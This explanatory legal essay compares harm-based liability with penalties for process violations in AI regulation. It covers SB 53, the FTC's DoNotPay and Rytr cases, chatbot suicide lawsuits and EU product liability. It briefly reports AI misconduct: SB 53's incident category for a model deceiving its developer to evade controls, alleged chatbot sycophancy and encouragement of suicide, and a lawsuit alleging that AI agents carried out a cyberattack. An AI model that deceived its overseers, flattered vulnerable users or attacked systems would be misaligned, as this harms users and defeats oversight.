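# Enforcing AI rules by process violation rather than demonstrated harm

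## What is the difference between punishing harm and punishing a broken rule?

Legal systems deal with dangerous conduct in two main ways. Courts can wait until someone is hurt and then make the person responsible pay, as in most accident law. Or a public authority can punish a firm for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt, as is common in fire safety, advertising and the sale of shares. Lawmakers writing AI rules face the same choice. It matters more than usual here because some of the harms they worry about would be too large for any company to pay for, or very hard to trace to one system.

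A hypothetical case shows the difference. A large AI developer publishes a safety framework, a document that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. In it, the company promises that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. As a launch date approaches, managers skip the test, and the company releases the model. The company still states on its website that every model has passed, and executives repeat this to investors when they sell new shares. A year passes without any harm.

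Harm-based liability arises only when the defendant has caused someone an injury or loss. Conduct-based enforcement penalizes what the defendant did or failed to do, without requiring proof that anyone was hurt. A developer commits a process violation when it misses a required step, which might be a test, a record, a report, a disclosure or a step in the firm's own written procedure. If no one is hurt, the developer has no harm-based liability, but it could still face several kinds of conduct-based sanctions.

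### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Shavell (2003) sorts legal interventions by when they happen. Authorities can prevent an act, for example by fencing in a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it or by refusing to let a nuclear power plant operate. They can punish an act afterward, whether or not it causes harm. Or they can impose a sanction only if it causes harm.

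One of Shavell's examples of punishing the act is authorities fining a hotel for operating without the sprinklers that a safety regulation requires, "regardless of whether a fire occurs". An inspector has to prove only that the sprinklers are missing, not that there was a fire or would have been one.

The same distinctions apply to the skipped test. Prevention would have meant requiring a licence, so that the developer couldn't release the model until a regulator had seen the test result. Punishing the act means fining the developer for releasing the model untested. Punishing the harm means making the developer pay after the model has helped someone carry out an attack.

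Whether a penalty is punitive or preventive can depend on which act one considers. Shavell points out that a person may brandish a gun before firing it, so intervening at that point prevents the shooting. Similarly, a fine for the skipped test punishes the release, but it may also prevent a later attack by making the next developer run the test.

A legal system can punish both the act and the harm it causes. Criminal courts punish attempted murder, but they punish murder more severely. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, describe public enforcement as a mixture in which sanctions for harm usually belong to criminal law, while sanctions for acts are very common in administrative law and regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the economic case for one or the other depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer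 could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what enforcement costs.

### From actual injury to breach alone

The laws that bear on the skipped test differ in how much the enforcer must prove about injury. Negligence, which is part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs that harm people or property), requires the most proof. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. Under the standard California jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

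A plaintiff might well persuade a jury that skipping the test was careless, but the claim would still fail if no one was harmed. A subscriber could try arguing that an untested model was worth less than the price, but that is a purely economic loss, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims of that kind. A successful plaintiff receives damages, which is money the defendant pays to make up for the injury, such as $3,000 for $3,000 of ruined property. Courts sometimes add punitive damages for especially bad behaviour, but only if the plaintiff has already proved the tort, which in a negligence case requires proving an injury.

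Consumer protection law requires less. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the statute, as printed in the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers could not reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits do not outweigh it. The words "is likely to cause" create a likely-harm standard, under which the enforcer must show that conduct was likely to cause injury, but not that it did. The year without incident after the release does not defeat such a claim, because a real risk does not always lead to harm. But a small chance of a terrible event is hard to call "likely", and the FTC would probably pursue the website instead.

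The FTC (1983) told Congress that it considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. No consumer has to have been misled. The agency presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. To act against the developer, it would need the web page and evidence that the test never took place, but not a customer who had read the page.

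If the FTC won, it would not collect much money at first, because its basic tool is an order to stop. It can generally seek a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state as punishment for breaking a rule, only if the firm breaks a final order, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or knowingly repeats a practice that the agency has already condemned in a contested case.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares, could charge the developer with making a false statement to investors. It would have to show that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that any investor lost money. The SEC also doesn't have to prove investor losses to obtain disgorgement, a court order to give up profits made by breaking the law. The Supreme Court settled this unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* on 4 June 2026 (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects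 Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). Shareholders who sue for damages themselves do have to prove a loss. In its brief, the Department of Justice (2026) cited statutes with that requirement and argued that Congress has spoken clearly when it has required economic loss in securities suits.

At the far end, a developer can be penalized for breaking a rule even if no harm results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, works this way. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable models, though each statute defines the term differently. The enacted text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained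 with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If one does not comply, it owes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

California's attorney general would therefore have to prove that the Act covers the developer, that the framework promised the test, and that the developer did not run it. The absence of harm would not rebut any of these points, though a court might consider it when setting the penalty. A developer that fully follows its framework has not broken this duty, even if its model contributes to a disaster. The victims would have to turn to tort law, which the Act leaves in place.

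Much of what people call enforcement without harm falls in the middle of this range. The FTC reasons that if a false claim is material, some consumers would probably have chosen differently without it, and that buying on a false basis is itself an injury. It writes that "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". On this view, a customer who picked the developer's model over a rival's because of the safety claim was injured even if the model worked perfectly. This is a thin notion of injury, and a reader may not accept it, but it means that disputes about whether the FTC punishes "harmless" conduct are partly about what counts as harm.

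Even SB 53 mixes the two approaches. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds in AGORA's copy involve harm that has already occurred, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

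### Four kinds of rule that need no injury

Rules that a firm can break without hurting anyone vary considerably in what they require, and SB 53 contains all the main kinds.

- **Bans on conduct.** A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or retaliate against safety staff who report such a risk to the authorities.
- **Duties to follow a process.** A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. The hotel's duty to install sprinklers is a close relative, although what the inspector checks there is a piece of equipment.
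- **Duties to disclose.** A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.
- **Duties to keep one's own published promises.** A large developer must do what its framework commits it to do.

Failing to follow a required process, make a required disclosure or keep a published promise is a process violation. A single omission can break several of these rules. The developer broke its promise by skipping the test, and it broke the ban on false statements by leaving the claim on its website. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results in the report that accompanies a release, so this developer had to either admit the gap there or commit another violation.

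The duty to keep published promises is unusual because the firm itself writes the promises. California law specifies which subjects a large developer's framework must cover, including how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, but it does not require this particular test. If the developer had never promised the test, skipping it would not have breached the framework. Read literally, the law would also have let the developer delete the promise before the release, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to keep its framework vague.

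### Fault and the choice of plaintiff

Whether anyone was hurt is a separate question from whether the defendant was at fault. People often assume that an enforcer that doesn't have to prove injury doesn't have to prove fault either. A rule can require proof of intent or negligence (carelessness), or it can impose strict liability, which makes the defendant responsible however careful it was. Each of these standards can apply with or without a requirement to prove injury.

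| Claim | Proof of injury | Proof of fault | Who sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Actual injury | Carelessness | Victim |
| Defective product | Actual injury | None | Victim |
| Deceiving consumers (FTC Act) | Likely injury, often presumed | None | FTC |
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | None | Intent to deceive | SEC |
| Misstatement in a share sale (section 17(a)(2)) | None | Less than intent | SEC |
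| Breaking one's own framework (SB 53) | None | None stated | California attorney general |

The two securities rows come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), which held that the SEC must prove "scienter", roughly an intent to deceive, under some antifraud provisions but not others. Whether investors were injured did not determine which provisions required that proof.

Suppose we change the invented case so that the managers ordered the test but an engineer forgot to run it, and everyone who wrote or repeated the safety claim honestly and reasonably believed it. As before, nobody is hurt. The charge of intentional securities fraud now fails, and so does the charge of false statement under SB 53, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The charge of breaking the framework still stands, because the exemption covers only statements.

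Who brings the case is another separate question. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, treats it as its own dimension, alongside the timing and type of sanction. The state can be the plaintiff in a civil case, and it need not be seeking compensation. A 1998 SEC speech made this point after describing a simpler pattern, in which victims sue over harm and the state punishes conduct. Its example of that pattern was the O.J. Simpson case, in which the state prosecuted Simpson for murder and lost, and private claimants then sued him for wrongful death and won. The FTC, the SEC and California's attorney general would all be civil plaintiffs of this kind against the developer.

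The state may also sue when there is an obvious victim. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that, the state alleges, the company's experimental AI agents carried out on the hosting platform Hugging Face. The title of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not list damages. Private people can sometimes act before any harm occurs by asking for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Shavell's example is an order against keeping ferocious dogs as pets.

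Private plaintiffs in US federal courts must also have standing, which means they must show an injury of their own before the court will hear the case. Even if Congress allowed any citizen to sue over a skipped safety test, a federal court would turn away a citizen whom the missing test had not affected. California avoided this problem by letting only the attorney general sue for SB 53's penalties. If the attorney general decides not to sue, a customer alarmed by the missing test cannot sue for the penalty and would need an injury to bring a negligence claim.

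## What must someone hurt by an AI system prove?

A private person injured by an AI system has grounds to sue, but to win a negligence claim they must also prove duty, breach and causation. An AI company can dispute each of these points, and lawsuits over chatbots have begun to show how.

Megan Garcia filed one of the earliest lawsuits over harm by an AI system in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to invented personalities on the chat app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go forward. Character.AI had settled by June 2026, as Stan reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), so no jury ruled on her claims.

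A larger group of suits concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought 12 of them under common management. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy spoke of suicide.

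### Duty

A person generally owes reasonable care to anyone their conduct foreseeably endangers. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway readily extended this duty to the app's own users. She wrote that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

People who didn't use the product have a harder time proving their case, especially when someone else's crime caused the harm. In one pending suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

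American courts do not usually hold one person liable for another's crime, but they make exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Some users confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, so a plaintiff could argue that the company has a similar duty. That argument looks weak if nobody at the company saw the conversation, but much stronger if the company's monitoring had flagged the user.

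Suppose the developer in the earlier example skips its promised biological weapons test, and someone later uses the model in an attack. The victims would be strangers to the developer, and the developer would make OpenAI's argument. But the victims would have a good reply, because a company that publicly promises to test for a danger cannot easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Breach, and a way around it

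In the economic model of reasonable care that Shavell (2005) sets out in *Liability for Accidents*, an injurer spends *x* on precautions, the chance of an accident is then *p(x)*, and the accident would do harm *h*. Reasonable care is the level of *x* that minimizes the total, *x + p(x)h*. Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. Without the test, the expected harm is $5 million. With it, the total is $3 million ($2 million for the test and $1 million of expected harm), so a careful developer runs the test.

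A court that applies this standard has to know what the precaution would have cost, how much it would have helped, and what the defendant did. Most of that information is in the developer's files. The ChatGPT plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing eight suits for trial would mean questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and retrieving terabytes of records. Chatbot testing also has no long-settled professional standard like the one for setting a broken leg. Shavell points out that a court cannot include in the standard a precaution it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Training decisions that nobody wrote down pose the same problem.

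A plaintiff can avoid all this by suing over a defective product. Product liability in the United States is often strict, so the plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI argues that product liability law does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

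Character.AI made a similar argument in Florida, that software is not a tangible good. Judge Conway rejected it in part. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions within it. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because any harm it does comes through words. The San Francisco families try to keep their claims about design by challenging design choices, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a tendency to flatter and agree.

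Garcia's victory was also preliminary, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Law professor Eric Goldman suggested in a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early wins like this might turn out to be "false hope".

### Causation

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that negligence claims against chatbot companies will depend on causation, which is probably right. Suicide rarely has one cause, so a defendant can point to an earlier illness, a family crisis or a bad year at school. It can also argue that the person's own decision broke the chain of causation. But the plaintiff only has to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor, not the sole cause. Transcripts help by giving these plaintiffs an unusually detailed record of what the chatbot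 said in the person's last hours.

Juries can accept that software design does psychological damage. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the verdict as a landmark, but it is a single verdict about social media, and an appeal court could disagree.

Causation would be much harder to prove for the skipped test. The victims would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back, and that the attacker would have failed without it. The last step may be the hardest to prove, because the developer would argue that the attacker could have got the same help from a rival's model or a university library. Under a standard California jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor in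 causing harm if the same harm would have occurred without it.

### Injury

The families of people who died can easily prove injury. Three of the first eight ChatGPT plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived, and they allege that the chatbot caused delusional disorders. Courts are more cautious about purely psychological injury and generally require it to be serious.

Claims for lesser injuries are much weaker. When eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, the injuries they listed included poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A taxpayer who followed bad advice has lost only money, which is seldom enough for a negligence claim. Someone who says a chatbot has dulled their reasoning would struggle to show any measurable loss. The harm may be real, and large in total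 across millions of users, but no single user has much of a case.

A plaintiff who proves every part of their case can still collect only what the defendant can pay. Character.AI, for example, went bankrupt in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Standing in federal court

Some statutes let private people sue over a procedural violation without proving the kind of injury that negligence law requires. In federal court, the standing requirement removes much of that right.

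In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot sue over a "bare procedural violation, divorced from any concrete harm". It gave a wrong postal code as an example of an error that would rarely hurt anyone. Thomas Robins had sued Spokeo, a people-search website, alleging that its profile of him was wrong about his age, wealth, job and marriage. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures to make the reports accurate. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which decided that the errors he alleged were harmful enough for him to sue.

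The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a large class of plaintiffs in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, marked people's files with an alert that their names matched a U.S. Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. It checked little more than first and last names. Sergio Ramirez discovered the alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them about $60 million.

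The Court ruled five to four that 1,853 of them could sue over the alerts and 6,332 could not. TransUnion had sent the smaller group's reports to third parties, such as lenders, and the majority thought being labelled a possible terrorist to them was close enough to defamation, which courts have long recognised as an injury. For everyone else, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's internal files. Justice Kavanaugh wrote, "No concrete harm, no standing." The law firm BCLP concluded that federal courts can no longer hear "no injury" class actions.

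TransUnion ran the same careless procedure on all 8,185 files, and the two groups differed only in whether anybody had asked for a copy. The larger group argued that TransUnion might have released their reports later, but the majority would not award damages for a risk that never came about. It did accept that a serious and imminent risk can justify an injunction. The class also complained that TransUnion had sent them wrongly formatted letters. Only Ramirez could sue over those because, as SCOTUSblog explains, nobody else had shown that they even opened the envelope.

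If an AI tool wrongly flagged thousands of job applicants as fraud risks, each applicant's standing to sue in federal court would likewise depend on whether an employer had seen the flag. State courts can set their own standing rules, so a plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court may still be able to sue in state court.

### Doctrines that loosen causation

Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove causation when enforcing it would leave every victim without compensation. They developed the main doctrines for cases involving drugs, medical errors and toxic waste, and none transfers easily to AI.

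**Market-share liability** comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours because her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and decades later she could not find out whose pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Any company that could not prove it hadn't made those pills would pay in proportion to its sales. On a $10 million judgment, a firm with 30% of the market would owe $3 million.

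This is fair only because the pills were identical. If every pill is equally dangerous, a firm with 30% of sales causes about 30% of the injuries, and over many cases it pays for roughly the harm it caused. AI models differ in what they will do and how well their safeguards work, so a careful developer with many users would pay for harm caused by a reckless one with few. The doctrine is also unnecessary in the chatbot suits, because the transcripts show which product the person was using. It might help if an attacker had run a freely downloadable model on a private computer and wiped the records, but the models that could have been used would still not be equally dangerous.

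*Sindell* also does not help when several models contributed to the same harm, since it deals with cases where one of many possible defendants caused the injury and no one knows which. If an attacker took part of a plan from each of three chatbots, the victims would rely on the ordinary rule that an injury can have several substantial factors. In a California negligence case, each defendant found responsible can owe all of the economic losses, but only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. If the jury put 90% of the fault on the attacker, the developers would together owe 10% of the damages for pain and suffering.

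**Loss of chance** covers victims who would probably have been hurt anyway. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would more likely than not have died even with prompt care, so under the usual rule his family would have recovered nothing. Washington's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Courts that follow this approach typically award a share of full damages equal to the lost chance, which here would be 14%.

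Loss-of-chance reasoning suits some chatbot deaths quite well. Suppose 100 users in crisis died after a chatbot responded badly, and a proper response would have saved 30 of them. No family can prove that their relative was among the 30, so the company pays nothing under the ordinary rule, while under loss of chance it pays each family 30% of the damages for the death. But a court would need evidence for the 30% figure. Oncologists have survival tables, and nobody has an equivalent for chatbots. If two apps and a doctor had all failed the same person, the court would need a separate figure for each. Most courts that accept the doctrine also limit it to medical malpractice, and California's appeals courts have rejected it even in those cases.

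**Medical monitoring** lets people who are not yet ill recover the cost of check-ups. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire and Rubber Co.* (1993), a tyre company's waste had contaminated the well water of families living near a landfill. The California Supreme Court held that such people could recover monitoring costs if their exposure made it reasonably certain that they would need monitoring. Other states require a present physical injury.

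A parent might use this doctrine to pay for psychological screening after a child had spent years with a harmful companion app. If the child had used three such apps, the parent would have to show that each one added to the need for screening. The doctrine offers almost nothing for catastrophic risks. When a developer releases an untested model, everyone bears a little extra risk of an attack, which no check-up can detect.

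### When the defendant broke a rule

A victim's case is easier to prove if the defendant broke a safety law, because under the doctrine of negligence per se (negligence "in itself"), the violation can substitute for proof of carelessness. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute or regulation, the violation caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

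Four of the first eight ChatGPT suits include such a claim. They rely on section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and one of them also cites manslaughter. This may not make the plaintiffs' case much easier to prove, because to establish the violation they must show that a company acted deliberately, which is harder than showing that it was careless.

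A process rule would serve plaintiffs better, because a violation is easier to prove. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content. Whether a company had a protocol is a matter of record. A plaintiff would still have to show that the law covers the chatbot, and a company selling a general assistant would contest that.

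The skipped biological test could work the same way, because a large developer that breaks its framework promise also violates a statute, SB 53. The Act targets catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Victims of a biological attack on that scale could say they suffered the harm the legislature meant to prevent, but the parents of one teenager could not.

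Under negligence per se, an injured person must still prove causation. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient had been paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not enough, and that the patient still had to show that poor treatment had caused the injury. New York later changed that rule by statute, but the problem is about to come up again. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it planned how their daughter should taper off her anti-seizure drug. If they are right, the schedule caused her death, rather than the lack of a licence.

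### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further in easing the victim's burden. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

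The Directive settles the dispute now before Judge Schulman by defining software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software does not count if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. The Directive leaves a second dispute open because its preamble excludes information from the definition. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper containing wrong advice is not a defective product. The case concerned an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. A chatbot company will surely argue that a harmful answer is more like the column than like a faulty appliance.

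People can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged private property and lost or corrupted personal data. Purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough on their own, so the rejected job applicant has no claim here.

The changes to proof matter most. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees in the Directive an acknowledgement that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in getting evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. American litigants already have broad rights of this sort, but in many European countries it is a considerable change. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

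- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that the claimant suffered;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can have the court presume a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

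A process violation can therefore help a victim more in Europe than under negligence per se. Breach of a mandatory product safety rule establishes the defect, which may in turn establish causation. A developer breaking its own published promise would not qualify, and a missing document might not either, unless the claimant could tie it to the danger that caused the injury. It is unsettled whether the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models count as product safety requirements.

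The Directive also works better for victims when several companies contributed to the harm. Companies responsible for the same damage are each liable for all of it, and a company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed. In Tran's example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the American company's legal responsibility is unsettled. In the EU, a patient could sue the chatbot's maker and, if the defect lay in the model, the model's commercial supplier as well. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear.

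In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of a duty of care had caused the AI system's harmful output. Victims of discrimination, whom the product rules leave out, could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Those victims must still rely on each member state's fault rules and prove causation as those rules require.

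## How does consumer protection law act without proof of injury?

People who sue in tort have to link their injury to something the defendant did. A consumer protection agency can often act without proving this, based on what a company told its customers or on a danger it created, before anyone is harmed. The FTC does this under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, and it needs to prove only unfairness or deception, not both.

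Deception requires a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. In Fair's (2019) version of the test, the claim must mislead consumers "to their detriment", but Fair adds that the FTC need not prove actual injury.

A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC set out this test in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994. Under the 1980 statement, trivial and speculative harms do not count, but a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. If a faulty AI shopping agent cost five million subscribers $3 each, hardly any would sue, but the FTC could treat the $15 million total as a substantial injury.

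### How a published promise becomes enforceable

No general federal law requires American companies to publish a privacy policy. But if a company publishes one and then doesn't follow it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can charge the company with deception. In 2020 the FTC brought a deception case against Zoom, which had told users that it protected their video calls with end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the participants could unlock them. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to the calls. The agency did not need to show that anyone had intercepted a call, and Zoom settled.

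A safety promise works the same way. A developer that writes "we test every model for biological risks" is describing its own practice, and the description becomes false when the developer skips a test. If it had written only that it planned to test, the FTC would probably have to show that the developer never meant to, or that it left the statement up after dropping the plan. The developer could also argue that customers don't read long technical frameworks and would not have chosen differently if they had known, but it would have to overcome the FTC's presumption that safety claims are material.

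Advertisers also need evidence for what they claim. The FTC holds that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product's performance implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. A seller without that basis has misled buyers even if the product turns out to work. A company can therefore break the law by advertising performance it hasn't tested, even if no rule requires the test.

### The "robot lawyer"

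The FTC (2024) announced five AI cases on 25 September under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which charged subscribers $36 every two months for a chatbot that produced legal documents.

The FTC first had to identify a representation, and DoNotPay had made many. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes advertisements for "the world's first robot lawyer" and for "ironclad" demand letters. DoNotPay also claimed that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. It displayed a glowing quotation that it attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a platform for young writers.

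The claims also had to be likely to mislead a reasonable customer, who would expect the service to apply the law to their own situation. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not trained any of its technology on a comprehensive and current body of law, its employees had not tested most of the legal features, and it had hired no lawyers to test them. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page demand letter. The FTC charged that the website claim was false and that the robot-lawyer claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so a lack of evidence alone could have been enough to support the second charge.

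Materiality was the easiest part, because these were express statements about what the product did, and subscribers would almost certainly care whether the legal documents were any good.

The FTC mentioned that subscribers had complained about unusable documents, but neither of its two charges depended on those complaints. Even Ferguson (2024), a commissioner wary of regulating AI, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he was happy to vote for the case. He thought it easy to imagine that relying on such documents "could have ruinous consequences", and did not identify anyone who had suffered them.

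DoNotPay settled, and the commissioners approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025. The settlement terms, set out in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, required the company to pay $193,000, notify customers, and stop claiming that its products perform like a lawyer or other professional unless it has reliable evidence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to also require audits before and after deployment. The agency refused in a letter, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), because it thought the advertising limits sufficiently addressed what the company had done wrong. DoNotPay could therefore keep selling an untested service as long as it described the service honestly. Deception law can punish a developer for falsely claiming to have run a safety test, but it is unlikely to punish one that makes no claims about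 testing.

### LabMD and the meaning of "likely"

Unfairness law could apply even to a company that makes no claims, and the FTC has used it against firms with careless data security. The case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, tested the limits of this power. An employee had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers. A security firm called Tiversa found the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. LabMD declined, and Tiversa gave the file to the FTC.

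The FTC could not identify any patient who had suffered identity theft. Its own administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015, reasoning that "likely" means probable and that the agency had shown only that harm was possible. The commissioners reversed the decision in 2016, holding that exposing sensitive medical information was itself a substantial injury, even if nobody misused it. They also held that conduct is "likely to cause" injury if it creates a significant risk, and that a low probability can be enough when the potential injury is large.

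The second holding would make unfairness a strong tool against catastrophic AI risks. Releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage would create an expected loss of $100 million, which the FTC could call likely injury under the commissioners' reading. But when the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit suspended the order during LabMD's appeal, it doubted that "likely" could reasonably include something with a low likelihood.

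*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) left open whether exposure alone is a substantial injury and how probable a harm has to be. The court assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, but it vacated the FTC's order because it thought the order was too vague for any court to enforce. The order told LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme without naming any particular act that the company had to stop or perform, even though a company that disobeys an FTC order can face heavy penalties.

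The ruling also affects how an agency would have to write an AI safety order. An order to run a named test before each release and keep the results would be much easier to defend than an order to "maintain a reasonable testing programme", which would invite LabMD's objection.

### Rytr: the complaint and the case for it

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for text such as emails and story plots. From April 2021, one of the templates produced customer reviews. The FTC's *Complaint*, also part of Operation AI Comply, described a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". Rytr returned a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews, and 24 of them had generated more than 10,000 each. One had produced over 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer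 handbags and watches.

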